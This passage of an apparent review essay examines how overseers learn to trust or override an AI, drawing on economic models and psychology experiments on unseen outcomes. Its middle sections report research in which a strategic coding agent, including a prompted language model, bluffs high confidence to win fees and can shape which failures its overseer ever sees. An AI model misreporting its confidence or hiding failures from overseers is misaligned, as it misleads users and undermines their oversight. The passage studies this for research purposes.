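De Véricourt and Gurkan begin with two benchmarks in which the overseer follows a fixed rule. Under "no interaction", she always acts on her own opinion and only watches the AI. She biopsies some patients the AI flagged and some it cleared, so she sees both its false positives and its false negatives, and her belief about the AI always converges on the truth.

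Under "no overriding", she orders a biopsy exactly when the AI flags a patient. She never finds out about the patients it cleared. Her belief now depends on how many of its alarms are correct, which reflects the prevalence as well as the quality of the AI. Per patient, the logarithm of her odds changes on average by

*p × share of ill patients flagged × ln 1.5 − (1 − p) × share of healthy patients flagged × ln 4*

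For the better AI, which flags 90 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy, this is negative when the prevalence is below 27.5 per cent. For the worse AI, which flags 60 per cent of the ill and 40 per cent of the healthy, it is negative below 69.5 per cent. Whichever AI she has, she comes to believe it is the worse one if the prevalence is below 27.5 per cent, and the better one if the prevalence is above 69.5 per cent. She learns which AI she has only if the prevalence is between those two figures.

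An overseer who is free to choose switches between these habits as her belief changes. Suppose the prevalence is 10 per cent and the AI is the better type. While she follows it, it flags 90 ill and 90 healthy patients in every 1,000. Half of the flags are false alarms, so her belief falls. Once her belief is below one half, she acts on her own opinion, orders biopsies for 75 ill and 225 healthy patients in every 1,000, and finds that the AI was right in 270 of these 300 cases. Her belief rises back above one half, she follows the AI again, and the cycle repeats without end. This is the decision maker who "hesitates forever" in the paper's abstract. She never fully ignores the better AI, but she regularly overrules it.

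Now suppose the prevalence is 80 per cent and the AI is the worse type. While she follows it, it flags 480 ill and 80 healthy patients in every 1,000, or six correct alarms for each false one, and her belief that it is the better type approaches certainty. If she had acted on her own opinion instead, her biopsies would have shown that the AI was wrong about 260 of 650 patients, and she would have correctly become certain that it was the worse type. Early luck can determine whether she ends up with the wrong belief or the right one.

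| Prevalence | The AI is better than she is | The AI is worse than she is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27.5% | She wavers for ever | She learns the truth |
| Between the two | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Above 69.5% | She learns the truth | She may become certain of the truth or of the opposite |

In a harsher variant of the model, the AI complements the overseer instead of competing with her. If the AI raises many alarms, she should order a biopsy only when they both find the patient positive. If it raises few, a positive from either should be enough. When the AI in fact raises few and the disease is rare enough, she always ends up certain that it raises many. As long as she acts on a positive from either of them, every biopsy that the AI alone prompts is, by selection, a case in which it raised an alarm, and these cases push her towards believing that it raises many. She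 then orders a biopsy only when both are positive, and misses ill patients whom only one of them had picked out.

All of this can happen even if the overseer doesn't dislike the AI. In a statement from ESMT Berlin, their business school, de Véricourt says that people usually attribute such overriding to an intrinsic mistrust of machines, but that this may not be the only reason. De Véricourt and Gurkan also examine how mistrust would affect the results. If the overseer only gives her own opinion extra weight when she decides, the pattern stays the same, within limits. If she exaggerates the AI's errors when she updates her belief, the outcome can improve or worsen. With the numbers above and a prevalence of 80 per cent, an overseer who counts each of the AI's errors twice learns the truth about both types of AI. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, an overseer who counts each error three times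 becomes certain that the better AI is the worse one.

### How much depends on ignoring the unchecked cases

A careful overseer might learn more from the patients who had no biopsy. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, the better AI flags 180 patients in every 1,000 and the worse one flags 420. If she notices how rarely her AI flags patients and how often it agrees with her, she has evidence about which type it is without any biopsy.

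De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who uses this evidence fully always learns which type of AI she has, even though she still thinks only of the patient in front of her. She also always learns this if she sees the truth about every patient. They also consider an overseer who gives the unchecked cases only part of their proper weight. In the example with the rare disease and the better AI, she stops wavering once that share exceeds 31 per cent.

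The failures in this model therefore come from how she updates her belief, and focusing on the present case does no harm without that habit. To use the remedy, though, she has to know the prevalence and the exact error rates of both types. If she is unsure how common the disease is, few alarms may mean either a good AI or a healthy group of patients. The overseer with the Beta(8,2) belief can't use the remedy at all, because there is no recommendation to count when she doesn't hand over a case.

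In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) consider a seller who knows that one of two models describes her customers and updates her belief correctly after every sale or refusal. Whatever prices she sets, her belief eventually settles, though it may do so before reaching the truth. By the same reasoning, an overseer whose opinion of an unchanging AI swings back and forth for years must be leaving out some of the evidence.

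### Rothschild's seller

Economists have known since the 1970s that even perfect planning doesn't guarantee that a learner finds out the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) tre" "ats a shopkeeper's choice of price as a bandit problem. She doesn't know how demand responds to price, and she learns from each customer only about the price she has set. She plans optimally over an unlimited future, valuing later profits somewhat less than earlier ones. According to Harrison and colleagues' summary of the work, such a seller is not, in general, certain to learn the true state of demand eventually.

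A careful overseer can stay wrong permanently for the same reason that Wei's lender stops lending for good after a run of defaults. Later gains count for less, so the loss from another trial can outweigh the value of its information. Short-sightedness makes permanent error far more likely but isn't necessary for it.

The overseer who quits at 72.7 per cent would lose 0.75 − 0.727, or 0.023, right answers on average by trying the AI once more. If she could learn the AI's exact accuracy and then use whichever of them was better, she would expect, given her current belief, to gain about 40 right answers over the next 1,000 cases. A test of 50 cases would tell her most of what she needs, and she would lose about one right answer by running it. She quits after a single failure only because she gives no weight to later cases. If she gave them some weight, she would persist through several failures,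 but a long enough run of them could still stop her.

Harrison and colleagues show how a short-sighted seller can get stuck without a run of bad luck. Under one of their two demand models, the probability of a sale at price *x* is 1.4 − 0.9*x*, and under the other it is 0.8 − 0.3*x*. Both predict that half the customers will buy at a price of 1, so a sale or a refusal at that price doesn't help her tell which model is right. That price also maximises her expected profit on the next customer if she gives the second model a probability of two thirds. For a seller who starts with even odds on the two models, their formulas imply a three-in-four chance that her belief drifts towards two thirds and stays there. She then loses a constant amount per customer for as long as she trades.

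Unlike de Véricourt and Gurkan's overseer, who can become certain of the wrong model, the stuck seller stays in doubt. But she acts as if the doubt didn't matter, much like the overseer who thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that the AI is better and never consults it.

### What occasional trials change

Suppose the overseer with the Beta(8,2) belief hands every twentieth case to the AI, whatever she thinks of it. She keeps seeing how the AI performs, so her estimate approaches its true accuracy and she can't stay wrong for good. If the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time, she gets five fewer right answers per 1,000 cases because of these trials. If it is right 85 per cent of the time and she has dropped it, then without the trials she gets 100 fewer per 1,000 than she would by relying on it.

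Harrison and colleagues prove that well-placed experiments keep their seller's total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. In one version, she experiments only when her belief comes close to the point where she would get stuck. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the loss from not knowing demand equalled the profit on about four customers with the best settings, but on as many as 144 when the test price was 1, the price at which both models predict the same sales. The guarantee covers only the case of two possible demand models, but the comparison between test prices also applies to oversight. An overseer who tries out the AI only on cases where it agrees with her is in effect testing at a price of 1.

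Trials help less if the overseer also ignores the cases she hasn't checked. In the example of the rare disease and the better AI, suppose she follows the AI but also orders biopsies for a random share of the patients it clears. Nearly all of these biopsies show that the AI was right, which raises her belief in it, but they outweigh the false alarms only if she biopsies more than 28 per cent of the cleared patients. That is about 230 extra biopsies in every 1,000 patients, which would find about three cases of disease. If she instead divides the evidence from each extra biopsy by the probability of ordering it, as EXP3 does with its losses, any fixed share will eventually correct her belief, though a small share will take longer.

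## What if the AI influences which outcomes are seen?

So far the overseer alone has decided which outcomes she sees. But many AI systems report how confident they are, and she may use that report to decide whether to hand over a case. If she sees results only for the cases she hands over, the AI's report affects what evidence she gets about the AI. Economists call this endogenous monitoring.

The AI's influence over which outcomes are seen does no special harm if the system reports its best estimate. It causes problems if the system gains from more use, for instance because its developer trained it to raise revenue or win good ratings from users.

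### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues analyse this problem as a game between the software engineer and the coding agent described earlier. The game has two rounds with one task in each, and every round runs as follows:

1. The agent sees whether the task is easy or hard for it.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The engineer either delegates the task for a fee *c*, or does it herself at a cost in effort of *e*. A finished task is worth *r* to her, and her own work always succeeds.
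4. She sees whether the agent succeeded, but only if she delegated.

The agent earns the fee whenever the engineer delegates a task to it, even if it fails at the task. She is unsure how able or honest it is. In the paper's numerical example, any agent succeeds at 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones, but an able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy and a less able one only 20 per cent. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent makes whichever report earns it the most fees over the two rounds. The engineer updates her beliefs about both traits correctly, but she considers only the current task and never delegates in order to learn about the agent.

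If the agent would succeed with probability *p*, delegating gives her *rp* − *c* on average, and doing the work herself gives her *r* − *e*, so she should delegate when *p* exceeds 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. With *r* = 1, *c* = 0.10 and *e* = 0.50, the threshold is 0.60. Delegating gives her an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, while doing either herself gives her 0.50.

Suppose she gives even odds on both traits and expects strategic agents to report high confidence every time. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and all get a high report. The other 50 are hard, and strategic agents report high on 25 of them. So 50 of the 75 tasks with high reports are easy, and the agent would succeed at 62 per cent of the 75. That is just above the threshold, so she still delegates after a high report. If she thought only 40 per cent of agents were honest, the success rate would be 59 per cent and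 she would do every task herself.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the engineer expects even strategic agents to report truthfully, and a strategic agent gets a hard task in the first round. If it reports high confidence, she delegates and it earns the fee. It will probably fail, but she will blame bad luck, because she believes that agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, and 15 per cent of those fail anyway. If it reports low confidence, it earns nothing, and she lowers her opinion of its ability, because able agents get fewer hard tasks. The agent therefore does better by reporting high confidence, so her expectation of truthful reports can't be right. The same is true in the second round, when the agent has no later fee to lose.

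Arghal and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that at least one side could do better by changing its own behaviour. Their proof for the first round assumes that the two sides don't settle on a second-round outcome when another would be better for both.

Once the engineer allows for bluffing, she may stop trusting the agent after a failure. Suppose the agent gives the first fee a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ. If a failure would lose it the second fee, bluffing on a hard task gains δ but has an 85 per cent chance of losing 1 − δ, so bluffing is worthwhile when δ is above about 0.46. The table gives the results for an engineer who delegates only after high reports.

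| If strategic agents always bluffed, she would trust the agent again after | A strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | Always |
| Success only | Always if δ is above 0.46, otherwise sometimes |
| Neither | Always if δ is above 0.5, otherwise sometimes |

The middle row shows the engineer with even odds on both traits. By the paper's formulas, a strategic agent with δ below 0.46 bluffs on 65 per cent of its hard tasks. At that rate, a low report lowers her probability that the agent is able from 50 to 20 per cent, but raises her probability that it is honest from 50 to 74 per cent. These changes offset each other, so she is undecided about delegating after a high report in the second round. If strategic agents bluffed more often, a low report would be such good evidence of honesty that they would gain by making one. If they bluffed less often, a low report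 would mainly be evidence against their ability, and they would do better to bluff.

Under-reporting means reporting low confidence on an easy task. It can benefit a strategic agent only if the engineer is at least as willing to delegate after a low report as after a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the engineer thinks strategic agents outnumber honest ones.

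In one of the paper's examples, she believes that 30 per cent of agents are honest and 70 per cent are able, and δ is 0.25. Strategic agents report low on all their easy tasks and high on 58 per cent of their hard ones, and she delegates only after low reports. An agent with a hard task can claim high confidence so that she keeps the task and never sees the agent fail at it. The same beliefs also support an equilibrium with ordinary bluffing, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

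### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model that it was strategic and able, and that it should maximise its fees. They also gave it its chance of success on the current task, either 85 or 15 per cent, and the engineer's payoffs and current beliefs. The model wrote down an estimate of the fees from each report, then chose which report to make. The researchers covered 100 combinations of beliefs and δ, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each.

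The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It reported low confidence on fewer than 2 per cent of the easy tasks, so there is little evidence from the experiment about under-reporting. In the combinations with the highest δ where the theory predicts that the model will always bluff, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time. Its stated expectations account for much of the gap between 72 and 100 per cent. Where the engineer was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68 per cent on average. Where it was certain to receive its second fee whatever it did, it expected less than half of that fee.

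The bluffing rate depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Four other versions produced rates from 62 to 86 per cent, all higher than the headline figure.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 82 per cent and it got 73 per cent right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86 per cent and its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, and the researchers could not establish why. When it reported confidence of 90 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

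### What the bluffing costs

Knowing about the bluffing may not help the engineer. Suppose an able strategic agent bluffs on 56 per cent of its hard tasks. Of 100 tasks, 80 are easy and about 11 are hard tasks with a high report. Delegating the easy ones gains her 20 units compared with doing them herself, and she loses 5 on the 11 bluffs. Even if she knows the bluffing rate, she can't tell which 11 reports to refuse, so she should still accept every high report, because 76 per cent of them lead to success.

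With a less able agent, 20 tasks are easy and about 45 are bluffs. She gains 5 units from the easy tasks and loses 20 from the bluffs. If she knows the rate, she should stop delegating. This avoids a net loss of 15, but she also gives up the 5 she would have gained with an honest agent.

Arghal and colleagues did this calculation for all 100 combinations over both rounds. An engineer who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she would have gained from honest reports. No user could recover 71 per cent of that loss, because the reports no longer carry the information. An engineer who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff therefore keeps about 52 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 32 per cent for the trusting engineer. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64 per cent are able, the trusting engineer does worse than she would with no agent.

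These figures depend on several assumptions. The experiment covered only the first round, but about two thirds of the loss comes from the second, where the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff. The calculation also applies the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although the model bluffed 11 percentage points less in a smaller test that gave it the less able role. A formula played the engineer, so no person read the reports. Over hundreds of delegated tasks, a person could notice that high-confidence tasks fail more often than the agent's reports imply, but two rounds give little opportunity to notice this. Most importantly, the researchers tested one model that they had instructed to maximise fees, and commercial agents may or may not have such an incentive.

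### Mechanics, critics and senior advisers

Economists had already studied advisers whom people can judge only after using them. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows in a model that an adviser's concern for its reputation can destroy all the value of its services. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains this result using the example of a car mechanic. Each customer meets the mechanic once and either hires him or leaves. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic finds out which. The customer gains *u* from the right repair and loses a larger amount, *w*, from the wrong one. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but not whether they were necessary.

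Suppose customers would stop hiring a mechanic after 100 engine replacements in a row. After 99, a good mechanic whose next car needs an engine will do a tune-up anyway, to prove that he isn't a bad one. The customer foresees this and doesn't hire him, so his business ends after 99 replacements. The same reasoning then applies after 98, and so on back to the first customer. If *u* is 1 and *w* is 2, a mechanic who gives future business more than three quarters of the total weight never gets hired, even if he is almost certainly good. This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself. Without that assumption, some hiring is possible, but his gains still shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient.

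The collapse depends on customers caring only about their own car. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. An organisation that uses the same AI for years can justify trials that a one-time customer would refuse. Arghal and colleagues also note that a forward-looking user would experiment, which would weaken the effect of unseen outcomes in their game.

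How the adviser is rewarded also matters. The coding agent loses a fee whenever it discourages delegation, but the expert in Camara's (2019) *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* cares only about reputation and so has a stronger reason to avoid having the advice tested. If an analyst advises against a start-up that most investors already doubt, nobody funds it and nobody learns whether the advice was wrong. Investors then tend to think the analyst was right, because the advice matched their beliefs. A high reputation can make this worse, because investors are more likely to follow a respected analyst's negative advice, which prevents the test. For some prior beliefs, a less respected expert can therefore be credible when a more respected one can't.

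Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, reach a related result for experts who recommend either a risky or a safe option. The public sees an informative outcome only if someone carries out the risky option, which is more likely when the expert is well respected. If the public also learns more about a respected expert from failures than from successes, such experts demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk. In the model, stricter gatekeeping makes risky recommendations rarer, while a bonus for successful ones makes them more common. If an AI responds to the same incentives, an overseer who often overrides its risky recommendations could have fewer of them to judge.

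### If the engineer saw the tasks she kept

Suppose the agent attempted every task, as in a shadow run, and the engineer saw its results even when she used her own work. Her threshold would still be 0.60, and strategic agents would still bluff in the last round. The bluffing rates in the table would also remain equilibria. In those equilibria, low reports come only from hard tasks, and every type of agent fails 85 per cent of hard tasks. She would therefore learn nothing new about the agent's honesty or ability from seeing the result after a low report.

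The example of under-reporting would no longer work. A strategic agent with a hard task couldn't hide a failure by claiming high confidence, because she would see the failure and stop trusting the agent. A low report would earn the agent a fee immediately without worsening its later prospects. Other equilibria with under-reporting might remain, since this argument covers only one example.

The 68 per cent loss would stay the same, because the trusting engineer in that calculation accepts every high report whatever she has seen. An engineer who knows the bluffing rate would have the most to learn in the 18 of the 100 combinations where she keeps even high-confidence tasks for herself. She now gets no results in those combinations, and a success could persuade her to delegate next time. Similarly, one more result could have persuaded an overseer to return to a good AI dropped after a single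 failure.

This would affect Camara's analyst more directly. A negative verdict would no longer prevent a test, so the analyst could no longer avoid judgement by falsely giving one. Some bias towards what the audience already believes would remain, because concern for reputation can produce it even when everyone sees the outcome.

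## How do people learn when they see, or do not see, the forgone outcome?

The overseers in these models change their beliefs by fixed rules, but real people forget results, guess at the ones they never saw and weigh some results more heavily than others. Psychologists have studied these habits since the 1970s, mostly with hiring decisions, computer games and small gambles, and without AI.

### The candidates nobody hired

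In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed a model to explain why people stay confident in their own judgement even though research often finds it poor. In the model, confidence depends on how often people get positive and negative feedback and how much each kind matters to them. Many decisions bring plenty of positive feedback even when the judgement behind them is bad. Suppose a manager interviews 1,000 candidates and hires the 200 she likes best, of whom 140 do well. She never learns how the other 800 would have done. The table shows three possibilities.

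| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 she hired | 140 | 60 |
| The 800 she rejected, if her judgement is good | 360 | 440 |
| The 800 she rejected, if her judgement is worthless | 560 | 240 |
| The 800 she rejected, if her judgement is worse than chance | 660 | 140 |

If half of all candidates would do well, she would have made 100 good hires by drawing lots, so her judgement added 40. If 70 per cent would do well, she would have made the same 140 good hires by drawing lots, and if 80 per cent would, she would have made 160. In all three cases she sees seven successes for every three failures, and she will probably conclude that she is a good judge of people.

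Even the top row can mislead her. If the company trains the people it hires, some of the 140 may have done well because of that training. A doctor who watches patients more closely after overriding an AI could make the same mistake, crediting the drug she chose for improvements that came from the extra care.

### Good beans that players never eat

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) studied this kind of learning with a computer game called BeanFest. The players, 88 Indiana University students, saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles and decided whether to eat each one. A good bean added 10 units of energy and a bad one took 10 away. Players learned nothing about a bean they declined, so the feedback was one-sided, as in apple tasting.

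After three rounds with 36 beans, the players sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They got 77 per cent of the bad beans right but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

This gap can arise even if a player remembers every result. Suppose she starts out wrong about 40 per cent of the good beans and 40 per cent of the bad ones, and eats only those she thinks are good. She corrects her errors about the bad beans by eating them, but she never eats the good beans she had thought bad, so she ends up right about every bad bean and only 60 per cent of the good ones. Real players forget and experiment, so their results were less extreme, but over the three rounds they also ate fewer and fewer bad beans and did not eat more of the good ones.

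Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether the gap arose because people pay more attention to losses. Half of the students also saw what each rejected bean would have done. If attention to losses were the cause, these students should still have learned more about bad beans than good ones. They learned equally well about both, while the gap reappeared among students who saw only the outcomes of the beans they chose. Full feedback didn't make students more accurate overall, but it did change which mistakes they made.

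Two further experiments encouraged some players to eat more beans. One, with 130 students, presented the game to some players as a chance to gain points and gave them mazes in which an animal looked for food. It presented the game to the others as a risk of losing points and gave them mazes in which the animal fled from a predator. The first group ate 69 per cent of the beans and the second ate 56 per cent. In the other experiment, with 137 students, players ate 73 per cent of the beans when good ones gained them 10 points and bad ones lost them 2, and 63 per cent when good ones gained them 2 and bad ones lost them 10. In both experiments, the players who ate more had a smaller gap between bad and good beans, but they still had one.

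Missing outcomes don't explain all of the players' caution. In the second experiment, players called about 57 per cent of new beans bad when the beans were equally similar to known good and known bad ones, and full feedback didn't significantly change this. An overseer with complete records of an AI's work might likewise distrust the AI on a new type of case that only half resembles an old failure.

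### Filling in what is missing

De Véricourt and Gurkan assume that an overseer leaves her belief unchanged when she gets no result. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found evidence that people instead reconstruct their experience from their general knowledge of the task, in effect filling in a missing outcome with the one they expected. Participants also performed no worse after selective feedback, contrary to a common concern.

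The hiring table shows how filling in missing outcomes could help when the manager's expectations about them are accurate. Suppose her judgement is good and half of all candidates would do well. If she counts only the people she hired, she will think that 70 per cent of candidates are good. If she realises that about 45 per cent of those she rejected would have done well too, and fills in their outcomes accordingly, she will correctly estimate 50 per cent.

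But she may assume that every candidate she rejected would have failed. She will then think that only 14 per cent of candidates are good, and she will remember making 940 correct decisions out of 1,000, when the true number is 580.

Filling in can also make an existing error harder to correct. The overseer who stopped using a good AI after one failure estimated its accuracy at 72.7 per cent, and one success would have been enough for her to use it again. Suppose she decides the next 100 cases herself and assumes the AI would have done exactly as well on them as she expected. Her estimate is still 72.7 per cent, but she is surer of it because it now has the weight of 111 cases instead of 11, even though she saw the AI handle none of the extra 100. She would now have to see 11 successes in a row before using it again.

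### Reading both outcomes in one's own favour

People may fill in missing outcomes with what they expect. Showing them the real outcomes helps, but they don't treat the outcomes of chosen and forgone options alike. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 20 people each. Every participant made 192 choices between pairs of symbols, each of which won or lost a point with some probability. One group saw only the outcome of the chosen symbol, and the other saw both outcomes.

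The researchers then fitted a standard learning model to the choices. In this model, a person keeps an estimate of each symbol's value and revises it after every result:

*new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)*

With partial feedback, participants had a higher learning rate for results that were better than expected than for results that were worse. People may prefer good news in general, or they may prefer news that they chose well. Partial feedback can't separate these explanations, because good news about the chosen option is always news that one chose well. The group with full feedback learned more from the forgone outcome when it was worse than expected. Participants gave more weight to outcomes that supported their choice, whether a win for the symbol they chose or a loss for the other one.

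The effect is easiest to see when both symbols do equally well. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for results that support the choice and 0.1 for results that count against it, and both symbols start with a value of 0. A person chooses A, and both symbols win a point. The value of A rises to 0.3 and the value of B only to 0.1. If both had lost a point, A would have fallen to −0.1 and B to −0.3. Either way, A ends up ahead by 0.2, although both symbols had the same result.

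A learner like this can keep preferring the worse option even when she sees both outcomes. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and she settles on B. With the same three-to-one ratio between the learning rates, her estimates drift towards a win rate of 67 per cent for B and 33 per cent for A. At rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a few bad results in a row will probably lead her to switch before long. At 0.03 and 0.01, the error could last for thousands of choices. Full feedback would have corrected the mistake of the overseer who dropped a good AI after one failure, but only because she weighed every result correctly.

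Palminteri and colleagues found that participants with full feedback chose the better symbol more often. The statistical evidence was borderline and came from two small groups in separate experiments, though the researchers note that it agrees with earlier work. Participants with a stronger bias did as well as those with a weaker one when the odds stayed the same. But in one condition the better symbol became the worse one after 12 choices, and the strongly biased participants were slower to switch, with either kind of feedback.

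*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024), which studies simulated learners, notes that research over the past decade suggests confirmation bias can also benefit individuals. The example above suggests one reason. If the learner settles on A, the better symbol, the bias moves her estimates towards 82 and 18 per cent instead of the true 60 and 40. The exaggerated difference makes her less likely to abandon A after a short run of losses.

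The bias may do more damage when people have to judge for themselves how good an outcome was. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) examines how people judged pain and mental effort after seeing cues unrelated to the true intensity. Expectations can change how intense something feels, but that alone only slows learning, and people's expectations should still approach the true average eventually. If people also learn more from experiences that agree with the cue, their expectations may never reach that average, and the cues' influence may even grow. An overseer who grades an AI's written work by her own impression could have both problems.

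### A worse option that usually does better

More feedback can also lead to worse choices even without confirmation bias. Yechiam, Druyan and Ert (2008), in *Observing others’ behavior and risk taking in decisions from experience*, give the example of a safe option that always pays $10 and a risky one that pays $20 nine times out of ten and loses $90 the tenth time. The safe option is better, because the risky one is worth only $9 on average. But anyone who sees both outcomes every time will see the risky option pay more nine times out of ten.

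Suppose a person takes the risky option when its last five results average more than $10, and one loss among the five brings the average below that. With full feedback, the five results update after every choice, whichever option she takes. The chance that they contain no loss is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so she takes the risky option in 59 per cent of her choices. With partial feedback, suppose she begins with the risky option. She keeps it until the first loss, after ten tries on average. She then switches to the safe option and never goes back, because she sees no further results from the risky one.

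The table shows how much worse each habit does over 1,000 choices than always taking the better option. The size of the rare loss varies across the three rows, but she behaves the same way in all of them.

| Rare loss | Average value of the risky option | Cost with full feedback | Cost with partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $11 | about $410 | about $990 |
| $90 | $9 | about $590 | about $10 |
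| $290 | −$11 | about $12,400 | about $210 |

In the first row, partial feedback leads her to give up a risky option that is slightly better than the safe one, as the hot stove effect predicts. In the other two rows, giving up the risky option protects her. With full feedback, she keeps returning to it because the last few results she has seen usually include no loss.

A longer memory would help, but with a loss of $90, she would need about 4,400 results before the difference between $9 and $10 exceeded two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. An overseer would face the same problem with an AI that is a little better than she is on most cases and disastrous on a few. A complete record of 50 or 100 cases where the two disagreed could easily make such an AI look like the better choice.

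### What people do with forgone payoffs

Experiments partly support this. Yechiam and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2006) found that showing forgone payoffs increased risk taking when the risky option had rare losses. They contrast this with *Foregone with the Wind* (Grosskopf, Erev and Yechiam, 2006), where the effect did not appear for risky options with equally likely gains and losses. Such an option doesn't do better most of the time, so seeing more of its results gives people no particular reason to choose it.

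Yechiam and colleagues then tested whether watching someone else's results has the same effect. They had 100 students each make 400 choices between a safe and a risky option, some alone and some with a view of another player's screen. The risky option lost 5 per cent of the time for half of the students and 50 per cent of the time for the other half. In both cases it was slightly worse on average than the safe one.

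Students who could see another player took more risks in both versions. The increase was larger in the version with the rare loss, but the evidence for that difference was borderline. The screen showed the exact odds and payoffs throughout, so the students took these risks even though they had the information they needed to avoid them. In a follow-up with 32 students, those who watched another player took more risks than those who only knew that someone was watching them. Seeing another player's results therefore seems to matter more than being watched.

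In *Description- versus experience-based choice*, Camilleri and Newell compared partial and full feedback directly, and their results make the effect look smaller. Their 120 students in Sydney worked on four problems, each with a safe option and a gamble. Some students read the odds and chose once. Others learned by making 100 choices with real payoffs, seeing either only the chosen option's outcome or both outcomes.

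Camilleri and Newell counted how often the students' final choice was the option that looks better to someone who gives rare events too little weight. The figure was 76.3 per cent with partial feedback, 75 per cent with full feedback and 37.5 per cent among students who had read the odds. People who learn from repeated choices thus give rare events too little weight whether or not they see the forgone outcome. The kind of feedback made more difference to the choices before the final one. In one of the two problems with a rare bad outcome, students with partial feedback took the gamble less often over the 100 choices than students with full feedback.

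These results suggest that a written warning about how often an AI fails badly may affect overseers in a way that a list of its past outcomes doesn't. But the warning could have less effect as overseers gain experience, since Yechiam and colleagues' students took more risks even with the odds on the screen.

### Options that get better or worse

People neglect rare events partly because they rely on recent results, which is sensible when an option changes. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, recruited 525 people online to make 100 choices between a sure 250 points and a gamble that paid either 500 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose steadily from 1 to 100 per cent for some participants, fell from 100 to 1 per cent for others, and stayed at 50 per cent for the rest.

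In both changing versions, the gamble was the better option for half the choices. Participants took it 55 per cent of the time when it was getting worse and only 35 per cent of the time when it was getting better. They noticed the decline quickly. When the gamble improved, they stayed with the sure option well after the halfway point, when the gamble had become the better option.

Even participants with full feedback were slow to switch to the gamble as it improved. Missing information can't explain their delay, as it could with partial feedback, where people who avoid the gamble can't see it improve. Participants who relied more on recent results adapted better both when the gamble improved and when it got worse, although relying on recent results also makes people overlook rare losses. An overseer whose AI improves with each update may therefore keep overriding it for too long, even if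 she can look up how its rejected recommendations would have turned out.

Full feedback slightly raised the overall share of gambles, from 44 to 47 per cent. When the odds stayed at 50 per cent, the share was 38 per cent with partial feedback and 44 per cent with full feedback. This fits the hot stove effect and suggests that seeing forgone payoffs can make people bolder even when losses aren't rare.

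Forgone outcomes are a poor guide when a choice affects later rewards. *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010) found that information about forgone rewards severely hindered people's ability to keep maximising their long-term gains, because it drew attention to the option with the larger immediate reward. Suppose one option always gives 3 points more than the other, but each time a person takes it, both options give 1 point less from then on. She should avoid it until only a few choices remain, yet every comparison of the two outcomes favours it by 3 points. A doctor who accepts an AI's answers to save time could be in this position if she loses skill as a result, because comparing outcomes for today's patient leaves out the effect on her later decisions.

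## How do people learn how far to trust an adviser?

The people in those experiments chose between symbols, beans and gambles. An overseer chooses between her own judgement and someone else's, and she often has an opinion before she hears the advice. Psychologists study this situation with the judge-advisor experiment, in which the participant plays the judge:

1. The judge answers a question alone.
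2. She sees an adviser's answer to the same question.
3. She gives a final answer, which may be her own, the adviser's or something in between.
4. In some experiments, she then learns the correct answer.

### Weight of advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events and gave them no feedback. In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees another student's guess of 1830. Suppose she settles on 1885. Researchers measure how far she has moved with

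*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

She moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, so the weight is 0.27. The weight ranges from 0, if she ignored the advice, to 1, if she adopted it. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight would have been 0.48.

The students' average weight was also 0.27. Their advisers were other students, whose average error was slightly smaller than their own (50 years against 56), so they had no good reason to favour their own guesses. Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. Psychologists call this tendency to give one's own opinion too much weight egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets and puts the average weight at 0.39. Descriptions of the adviser made some difference in the same meta-analysis, with people moving 32 per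 cent of the way towards advisers who sounded poor and 48 per cent towards those who sounded good.

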